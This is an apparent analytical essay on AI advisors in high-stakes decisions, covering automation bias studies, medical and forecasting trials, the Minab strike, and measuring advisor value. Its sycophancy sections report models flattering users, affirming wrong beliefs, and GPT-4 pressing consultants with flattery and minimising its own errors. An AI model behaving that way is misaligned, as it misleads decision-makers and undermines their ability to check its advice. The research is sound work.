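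An AI's explanation of a forecast can also show that the forecast adds little. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI forecast decisions on American interest rates about as well as the market did. The AI explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. A bank that already watches those markets would learn almost nothing from that forecast.

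Some organisations now publish AI forecasts with the reasoning behind them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and reasoning from three AI systems beside the probabilities of human experts. Apart from any effect on accuracy, a list of reasons helps officials explain their decisions, as a minister who closes a border must do to parliament and the courts. However, the listed reasons may not be the ones that produced the forecast, and a minister can use them to avoid responsibility as easily as they could use a percentage.

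## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the advisor misses

Reasons help a decision-maker only if someone checks them. People who work with automated systems often check too little, and this automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as dropping a financially sound supplier because an AI reported that the supplier was about to go bankrupt. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, such as placing a large order with a failing supplier because the AI's report didn't mention the supplier's debts.

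The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both kinds of error in pilots of planes with computerised displays.

### Missed gauges in a flight simulator

The classic experiment is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same study. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

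The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and map were always correct but that the aid might not be.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. On average, they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain their errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors.

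Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 89 correct responses against 84. The 1999 paper's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only for the events where the aid failed. The aid's correct prompts added about 11 correct responses, and its failures removed about six. A real airline might still reject the aid if it tended to fail on the events that mattered most.

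### When a list looks complete

Omission errors are probably the greater danger with an advisor that points out overlooked considerations, because a reader can check a false warning but not a point the advisor leaves out. The students could have looked at their gauges, but a board that is buying a company has no similar way to check for a risk that nobody has mentioned. A long, well-organised list also makes the search behind it look thorough, and in the experiment with pruned fault trees, even mechanics were poor at noticing missing branches.

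Suppose an official working alone finds half of the serious problems in a plan, and an advisor finds 60% of them. If the official still searches as carefully and finds half of the problems the advisor missed, together they find 80%. If the official reads the advisor's list and stops looking, they find 60%. With an advisor that finds only 40%, an official who stops looking does worse than one working alone, even if every point on the list is true and important.

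As an AI advisor improves, it misses fewer problems, so people gain less by looking for the ones it missed. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. In the example, the official's own search raises the share of problems found by 20 percentage points when the advisor finds 60% of them, but the same amount of work adds only two points when the advisor finds 96%. An official with other things to do will reasonably start to skip the search, and nobody will notice until a missed problem leads to disaster.

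### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and people can follow or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Omission errors also fit in the table if the advisor's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

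Someone can avoid all over-reliance by ignoring the advisor, so a remedy for automation bias has to be judged on the right advice people reject as well as the wrong advice they accept. Suppose 90 of an advisor's 100 points are right. A trusting reader accepts all of them, including the ten wrong ones. A sceptical reader who accepts 80% of the right points and rejects 80% of the wrong ones accepts only two wrong points but rejects 18 right ones. The sceptic does better only if accepting a wrong point does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true when the advice is to give a drug that might kill the patient, but is less likely when it is to run another blood test.

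Under-reliance is common too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model working alone did better than physicians who could consult it. According to an August 2026 article in Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do this most. Penda's clinicians had at least some of this problem, since they often followed red alerts only partly or not at all. Making such people more suspicious of AI could do more harm than good.

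### Planted errors in medical cases

The simplest way to measure how often people accept wrong advice is to plant errors in the advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

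The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which version.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
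|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. This is an average over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the errors did no harm on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The harm was probably greater among physicians who read the advice, because consulting it was voluntary and only about 70% did so, as NEJM Clinician notes.

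So doctors can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so doctors whose advice was wrong half the time may still have done as well as they would have alone.

Half is an unusually high error rate, and it gave the physicians more chances to notice that something was wrong than a better system would. A rare error might be even more likely to go unnoticed. The planted errors were also in diagnostic recommendations, so the trial doesn't show how often physicians would catch a false consideration.

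### Reasons that persuade without improving decisions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch more errors when an AI explains its verdicts. In the study, 228 people screened 48 proposals. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), the proposals came from a competition on global health equity, and the screeners were 72 experts and 156 community members. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only the AI's verdict on each proposal, and others saw the verdict with a written rationale.

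Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its verdict, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the verdict made screeners comply more but did not improve their decisions. Reasons were most persuasive when they were coherent and consistent across the judging criteria. But coherence is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because a language model can write a coherent case for either verdict, as GPT-4o did with the scan of a possible blood clot.

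Accounts differ on whether the explained verdicts helped at all. The conference paper reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI advice than with no AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account from August 2026, says that only the bare verdicts brought screeners closer to the benchmark, the judgment of four human experts. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that the reasons led screeners to reject substantially more ideas that the experts would have advanced. Experts can be wrong about new ideas too, so some of those rejections may have been sensible.

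An advisor that supplies considerations writes text much like these rationales, but without the verdict. Leaving out the verdict may remove some of the pressure to comply, but it also removes the bare recommendation, which according to Okoone was the only part that improved decisions. The stronger effect on rejections is a particular concern, because an advisor meant to find overlooked problems will mostly produce reasons to reject. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest testing systems that give reasons both for and against a proposal.

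### Knowing a little about AI

National security agencies need to know which staff are most likely to rely too much on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected these to be people who know a little about AI. They reasoned that people with no knowledge of AI would distrust it, those with some would overestimate their understanding, and those with a lot would know its limits.

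The researchers tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

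As predicted, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with background in AI. It was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. The last figure is less certain because few people were near the top of the scale. People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well in practice.

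These figures don't measure over-reliance directly, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more good advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. That is reasonable for a ten-second task, but the public is a weaker stand-in for an analyst who has a week to check a claim and whose career may depend on the answer.

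### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and AI's role is disputed.

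凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that US analysts noticed in 2019 that the site was no longer military, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If this account is true, those staff would have made an omission error by relying on the absence of a warning from Maven.

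Other accounts put more of the blame on people. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In March, sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have found the school. Both views could be right about different software, because a tool for planning strikes quickly may miss a school that a tool for finding schools on a target list would catch. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features of the second kind.

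Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision in the AI-assisted Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). That would matter for legal responsibility, but it wouldn't rule out automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can erode people's ability to control the systems they are supposed to oversee.

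### Warning people about the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the problem. Skitka tried several versions of this in a second study, with 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

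Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those told only that they could check. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect, and neither did the word "Verify" or a second crew member. The last result should worry organisations that rely on a colleague's signature as a safeguard. The study counted only the two kinds of error, so it can't show whether the students who learned about them also ignored more correct instructions.

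Nothing in the study reduced omission errors, which averaged about 1.9 out of six. This is likely because people get a cue to check when the aid gives an instruction, but not when it fails to announce an event.

### Deciding first

Having people write down an answer before they see the advice is the remedy most likely to reduce omission errors, because they have to search the evidence without help before the advisor's list can make the search seem finished. It also records their initial answer, so an organisation can later check how often the advice changed it and whether the change was for the better.

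The evidence that deciding first improves decisions is weak. In the trial that compared doctors' diagnoses with an AI's, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. But that AI was usually right, so doctors could do well by deferring to it. A fair test would use advice with planted errors and omissions. Deciding first doesn't stop people from changing their minds, since participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment all answered first and still changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice.

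Working out an answer before seeing the advice takes time. It adds little work for a radiologist who would look at the scan anyway, but a lot for a minister who asked for advice because there was no time to read the file. Someone who rushes a first answer may also become attached to it and reject good advice.

### Forcing people to stop and think

Software can slow people down when they receive advice. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people adopt an AI's suggestions more critically if the software delays the suggestions or shows them only on request. Delays take time in every case, including when the advice is right. Making people ask has a less visible drawback, because the software can't warn users who don't ask, and users of the first version of Penda's tool often didn't. Some people may give up,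 as many did in BIT's trial when using the assistant that encouraged reflection.

Tao and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which people had to write a reason for each decision. Students on a data science course drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a fabricated theory with invented references or a data source unrelated to the project. The main comparison was between 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to justify each choice.

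| | Accept or reject only | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time among the other students | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

This is the best result for any of these remedies, because students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones. Each student spent about three extra minutes and accepted roughly one fewer flawed suggestion. The same requirement would be less worthwhile with a better advisor. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed instead of half, and people behaved the same way, avoiding each flawed suggestion would take about 15 minutes of writing. A hospital might accept that for decisions about surgery but not for every prescription.

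The students' reasons were often superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". They explained mistakes in logic better than they explained why a suggestion didn't suit the project. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having to stop at each suggestion. The experiment covered a single class, and people who must write such reasons every day could soon start pasting in a stock phrase. The experiment also tested only how students responded to suggestions they were shown, so it provides no evidence about omission errors.

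### Showing how confident the advisor is

If an advisor could mark its doubtful points, readers would know where to spend their time. General statements about reliability seem to do little. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an AI advisor as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the share of changed answers by less than two percentage points. In Tao and colleagues' study, all students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to write reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

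A signal attached to each point could be more useful, provided it is accurate. Penda's colours were such a signal, but some records marked green still contained diagnostic errors. A clinician who took green to mean the diagnosis was correct would have made an omission error in some of those cases. The opposite mistake is to ignore a good point because the advisor marked it as doubtful. This is a particular risk with rare dangers, because readers can easily confuse "unlikely to happen" with "unlikely to be worth considering". An advisor could avoid this confusion by stating its confidence that a point is true separately from the likelihood of the danger.

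Confidence signals cover only the points an advisor raises, so the advisor could also state what it has not examined. For example, it could say that it read the contracts but not the correspondence, or that it did not check the date of any satellite image. Unlike a general disclaimer, a specific statement like this helps the reader see where to look. If the reports about Minab are right, such a statement might have corrected the belief that the software was checking for old intelligence. These statements take only seconds to read, but people may learn to skip them, so researchers need to test them using advice with deliberate omissions as well as planted errors.

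## How an advisor can strengthen an error already held

An advisor can also do harm by making decision-makers surer of their own mistakes, whereas automation bias begins with a mistake in the machine's output. A minister who wrongly believes that a neighbouring country is bluffing might discuss it with an AI for an hour and come away with better arguments for the same belief. Deciding before consulting the AI, one of the remedies for automation bias, may make this worse, because it gives the AI something to agree with. In the trial with American doctors, the AI was far more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses if it had already seen them.

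### Agreeable models

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. Training on users' ratings is one cause, since people often rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. The company admitted relying too much on momentary likes and dislikes, according to TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news report.

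Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models responded that the poster was not at fault. Because of how the posts were chosen, every disagreement with the readers counts as flattery, although the readers may sometimes have been wrong.

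The team then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less often. People who talked to the more agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and thought its answers were better. The agreeable version mentioned the other person less often, so part of the harm may have come from a missing consideration. *Science* published the work in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than thinking alone.

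Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a task with a right answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Participants guessed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received another sequence from an AI based on GPT-5.1, and guessed again, for three rounds.

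| Sequences the AI showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ones that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the model chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Ones that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the model had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The group with random numbers had the most dropouts, but about 25% of that group found the rule even if every dropout is counted as a failure.

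Contradicting people's guesses helped less than ignoring them, as the random condition did. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the contradicting AI might show 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but invites another nearly as narrow, such as "goes up in equal steps". An advisor that looks at the evidence before hearing the decision-maker's view would be closer to the random condition.

Even a perfectly rational person can become overconfident if they assume an example was random when the AI chose it to match their guess. Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and one in a hundred random even sequences goes up by two. If 8-10-12 was drawn at random from the sequences that fit the rule, it was 100 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the person should be 99% sure of that rule. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 to match a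 guess of "going up by two", it would have shown such a sequence under either rule, so the person should stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. Let d₀ be the first piece of evidence and d₁ an example that the AI picks to fit the person's current hypothesis. If people mistake d₁ for an ordinary observation, then on average:

E[P(h|d₀,d₁)] = P(h|d₀)

The average belief in each hypothesis across many people stays where it started, while each person grows more certain. If the first evidence makes a hypothesis 70% likely, after enough rounds about 70% of people will be nearly certain of it and the other 30% nearly certain of something else.

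### Evidence that agreeable advice can still help

The broadest experiment on the subject, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), suggests the opposite. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owes, and how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

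The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point that supported the person's leaning, and 62% of the points it raised did so. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. On questions with a right answer, accuracy improved slightly. Confidence also rose, which is not necessarily a fault when accuracy improves too.

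Telling the chatbot to make people feel confident in the view they already leaned toward roughly doubled its slant and shrank the benefit. Even so, this version didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people who discussed their quarrels with an AI preferred the agreeable one, perhaps because people want sympathy when they discuss a quarrel but competence when they discuss a tax bill.

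This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't usually cancel out the value of advice. It is weaker evidence about leaders, because the participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier and would have lost nothing by abandoning them. By contrast, the analysts who believed Curveball had already put his story in a major intelligence estimate.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages of their conversations to 54 other models from eight companies. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were not clearly worse than older ones. According to TechInsider, Stanford researchers later repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including the habit of agreeing with the user. The two studies covered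 different periods and used different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. To find out how sycophantic a particular model is, a buyer should test it on the kind of question it will have to answer.

### Misleading someone with true points

An advisor can mislead a careful reader without saying anything false, simply by leaving facts out. Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether a new railway will pay for itself. Five each double the odds that it will, and five each halve them, so a reader who started at even odds and knew all ten would put the chance at 50%. If the advisor raises all five favourable facts but only three unfavourable ones, a reader who takes the list as complete will put the odds at 2⁵ to 2³, or four to one, which is an 80% chance. Five of the advisor's eight points favour the railway, almost exactly the slant that Conlon and Schwardmann measured in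 an ordinary chatbot.

The same list has the opposite effect on someone who already knew only one side. A minister who knew only the five favourable facts would start at odds of 32 to one, or 97%. Only the three unfavourable facts would be new to this minister, and they would lower the estimate to 80%. Something similar may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved towards the middle, since people tend to know the arguments for their own side already. If so, a slanted advisor does the most harm to people who start with an open mind, or who count familiar arguments a second time because they sound better in the AI's words.

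Users can detect flattery by asking the same question in two separate conversations, favoring one answer in the first and the opposite answer in the second. If the advisor's list of points changes with the view the user expresses, the advisor is following the user. But an advisor whose owner wants the railway built would pass this test, because it would give the same slanted list to supporters and opponents.

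To catch that, someone needs a list of considerations from another source. Conlon and Schwardmann had a codebook of 201 considerations, sorted by the side they favoured. A transport ministry could ask engineers and economists to draw up such lists for a sample of past projects, then check whether the facts the advisor left out mostly favoured the same side. The ministry would also have to judge how important each omitted fact was, because an advisor that raised nine of ten objections could still have left out the one serious enough to reject the project.

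### Questions that carry the mistake

A question can contain a mistaken assumption even when the person asking it expresses no opinion. "How can we make the sanctions work faster?" assumes that they work at all. An AI that answers the question as asked might offer six ways to speed them up, and those suggestions make it look as though somebody has checked that the sanctions work. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

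Conlon and Schwardmann used pairs of opening messages that described the same decision but differed in which way the user was leaning. The chatbot's first reply was about 23 percentage points more likely to include a point if that point favoured the stated leaning. These leanings were stated openly, and a model may be less likely to detect an assumption buried in a question. People don't reliably notice their own assumptions either. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched the web for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and didn't recognise that the wording was slanted.

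Leaders asked slanted questions long before they had AI, and good staff can resist such questions. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) gives an example from January 2025. The White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the conditions for using a 1798 law on enemy aliens. Curlee, a former CIA analyst then working at the White House, passed the question on. The council answered that the gang had not come at the Venezuelan leader's direction.

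A designer could have an advisor do the same by stating the assumptions in a question before answering it. For the sanctions question, the advisor could first point out the assumption that sanctions have some effect on the other government's policy, and give the evidence for and against such an effect. A leader in a hurry may find this irritating. An easier check is to have a colleague who disagrees with the leader write a second version of the question, and then compare the answers.

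### Arguing with the advisor

A decision-maker who doubts an AI's answer will naturally ask it to justify itself. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the business school MIT Sloan, Walsh describes what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

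When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider range of tactics, such as presenting mistakes as minor or telling the consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while defending the original answer. The researchers thought the exchange gradually came to resemble a sales pitch.

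In that study the conclusion came from the model. The danger is greater when the model's first answer endorses the user's own mistake. Suppose a chief executive leans towards a bad acquisition and the model agrees. A day later the executive has doubts and returns to the same conversation to test them. Because the model has already endorsed the acquisition, it responds to those doubts with new arguments for going ahead.

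Models also have the opposite fault of giving way when users disagree, which is the main reason to doubt this account. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In the trial with American doctors, the AI gave way at once when a doctor corrected it about a fever, and the doctor was right. GPT-4 is also an old model, and Walsh's article doesn't give the share of consultants who chose a worse brand because of GPT-4's persistence.

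Whether a model tends to keep its answers when challenged or change them, its reaction may be weak evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a third of a model's answers are wrong, and it keeps 85% of its answers under questioning whether they are right or wrong. A third of the answers it keeps are still wrong, so the questioning gives a user no reason to feel reassured. If the model kept 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, the share of wrong answers among those it kept would fall to 20%, and questioning it would be worth the effort.

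According to Walsh, the researchers suggest that people check facts outside the chat and that companies run a separate AI to criticise the first one's output. The second AI helps most if it starts from the evidence without seeing the earlier conversation, which includes the first AI's attempts to persuade.

### Objections for the record

Recording an objection can protect a bad decision from later challenge. Suppose a board asks its AI advisor for objections to a merger, copies them into the minutes, writes "considered" beside each one and approves the deal. Six months later, a director raises one of the same points, and the chair replies that the board has already dealt with it. Without the AI's list, the director's point would at least have been new.

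The evidence that this happens with AI is indirect. Nemeth found that people who had faced an assigned dissenter produced more thoughts supporting their original view, and some design students felt surer of ideas they had "tested" against an AI. Intelligence agencies have more experience with recorded dissent. Curlee notes that before the invasion of Iraq, the informant Curveball's claims reached the public while the dissents stayed classified. Reforms after the invasion strengthened the rules on dissent so that analysts could put minority views in footnotes and take complaints to an ombudsman. Curlee now considers these rules too weak because they bind analysts but not the leaders who bury their work.

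AI may also make recorded objections less informative. If software adds a page of objections to every proposal, the page doesn't show that anyone was worried or that anyone read it.

Records can still help people who weren't part of the decision. An inquiry can use them to find out what a minister knew, and a minister who expects an inquiry has a reason to take the objection seriously. Curlee wants the US Congress to require agencies to explain in writing why they withdraw or substantially revise an assessment, and to preserve the dissents, so that directors can overrule their analysts but "not in the dark". A board could do the same with an advisor's objections by writing a sentence on why each one doesn't change the decision and what evidence would, instead of marking it "considered". Doing this for ten objections would be a lot of work, so the board would need to choose the two or three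 that matter.

### The same model in many offices

When several offices consult the same model, they can all miss the same thing and then feel reassured because they agree. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) warns that shared models create blind spots across organisations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if a model has an undisclosed position on a contested subject, that position spreads into the decisions of everyone who consults it.

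Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and an advisor notices 60% of flawed plans and never raises a false warning. Three ministries each ask an advisor about the same plan, and none of the advisors finds a problem. If the advisors make their mistakes independently, the chance that the plan is flawed drops to 0.7%. If all three run on one model and miss the same flaws, it drops only to 4.3%, the same as if only one ministry had asked. A cabinet that assumes the advisors are independent in the second case will underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

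Real cases should fall somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where. One hint comes from the 2023 forecasting experiment, in which people who used the same biased assistant had a less accurate median forecast once the Bitcoin question was left out. Studies also show that models from different companies share at least one fault, sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite a test of seven model families in which users stated a wrong belief along with their question. The models agreed with the belief 64% of the time on average, and even the least agreeable family did so 47% of the time. Switching supplier would therefore reduce this problem but not remove it. These figures don't show whether two models would overlook the same weakness in a war plan, which depends on what each has learned and what documents it can read.

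Human offices share blind spots too, since their staff went to similar universities and read the same intelligence reports. When offices share a model, some of its blind spots are easier to correct, because an agency that discovers one can tell every office at once. Agencies can also give each office's advisor different documents, or have one ministry do its own search before it consults any AI, so that agreement between the offices is stronger evidence that they are right.

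### Advisors where candour is punished

An AI has no career to lose, so it could be most useful to leaders whose staff are afraid to speak. It also has no ambitions of its own, so a president who suspects officials of disloyalty might listen to a sound objection from an AI but dismiss the same objection from an official as a manoeuvre.

Recent events in the United States show why this would matter. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, denounced the National Intelligence Council's answer about the Venezuelan gang, and her chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it. When he refused, Gabbard removed him, according to Curlee. She later revoked the security clearances of 37 people. Before the war with Iran, the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over damage assessments that contradicted the president. Curlee believes analysts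 have learned to keep quiet, and links their silence to the White House's apparent surprise that Iran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz.

The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the political use of intelligence. Curlee concedes that a CIA review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed timetable. Curlee also served inside the system under attack and is arguing for its reform. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) describes a wider decline in the rigour and neutrality of the director's office, but it isn't independent support because Curlee co-wrote it. The causal claim about Iran is the hardest to establish, because nobody can count the warnings analysts decided not to write.

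Officials couldn't sway an AI advisor with threats, but they could tamper with its work. Curlee describes a general in Baghdad who, in March 2005, sat down at the young analyst's laptop before a call with the president and deleted a graph of rising attacks. He could have deleted an AI's graph just as easily. Officials can also choose the questions, and an advisor that leans towards the user's view may give in to a slanted question sooner than the council did. An official who dislikes an answer can keep rewording the question until they get one they prefer, then show the president only that answer.

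DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, argues that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape decision-making and the limits on executive power. Whoever writes such a model's instructions could tell it to treat a policy as settled or to leave out certain sources. When Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, his colleagues knew and the public found out. Someone might change a line in an AI's instructions without anyone else knowing, and the advisor would still sound as candid as before.

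Curlee's proposals for protecting people suggest how to protect an AI advisor. Congress could require written notice when someone removes the council's chair, and the ombudsman could send an independent review of the removal to the committees that oversee the agencies. The same committees could receive a record of every change to the advisor's instructions and sources, and could ask it a fixed set of test questions before and after each change. Neither measure would help much if the committees sided with the president.

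The advisor would still depend on candid people for its information. The CIA has retracted 19 finished assessments, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, that its director said failed to meet standards of objectivity. If the agency also removed them from the files an advisor searches, the advisor couldn't raise what they contained. Nor could it find a doubt that a frightened analyst never wrote down. Margaret Henoch emailed her concerns about Curveball, but she might not have done so in an agency where such an email could end a career.

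## How to measure what an advisor is worth

A candid advisor with access to every file could still do more harm than good, because people may drop sound plans over its false warnings. To find out, an agency has to put that harm on the same scale as the losses the advisor prevents. For someone who would go ahead with a plan unless a warning stopped them, the advisor's average value per plan is:

value = P(flaw) × catch rate × heeding of true warnings × loss avoided − P(sound) × false-warning rate × heeding of false warnings × gain forgone − cost of attention

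The catch rate is the share of flawed plans the advisor warns about, and the false-warning rate is the share of sound plans it warns about. Heeding is the share of those warnings that lead the person to delay.

In the earlier launch-or-delay example, 10% of plans are flawed, launching a flawed plan loses 100, and launching a sound one gains 20. The noisier advisor warns about 60% of flawed plans and 50% of sound ones, and we assume that reading its warnings takes no time or effort.

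| Share of warnings heeded | Losses avoided | Gains forgone | Value per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| 80% of true, 20% of false | 4.8 | 1.8 | +3.0 |
| 81% of true, 65% of false | 4.9 | 5.9 | −1.0 |
| 86% of true, 41% of false | 5.2 | 3.7 | +1.5 |

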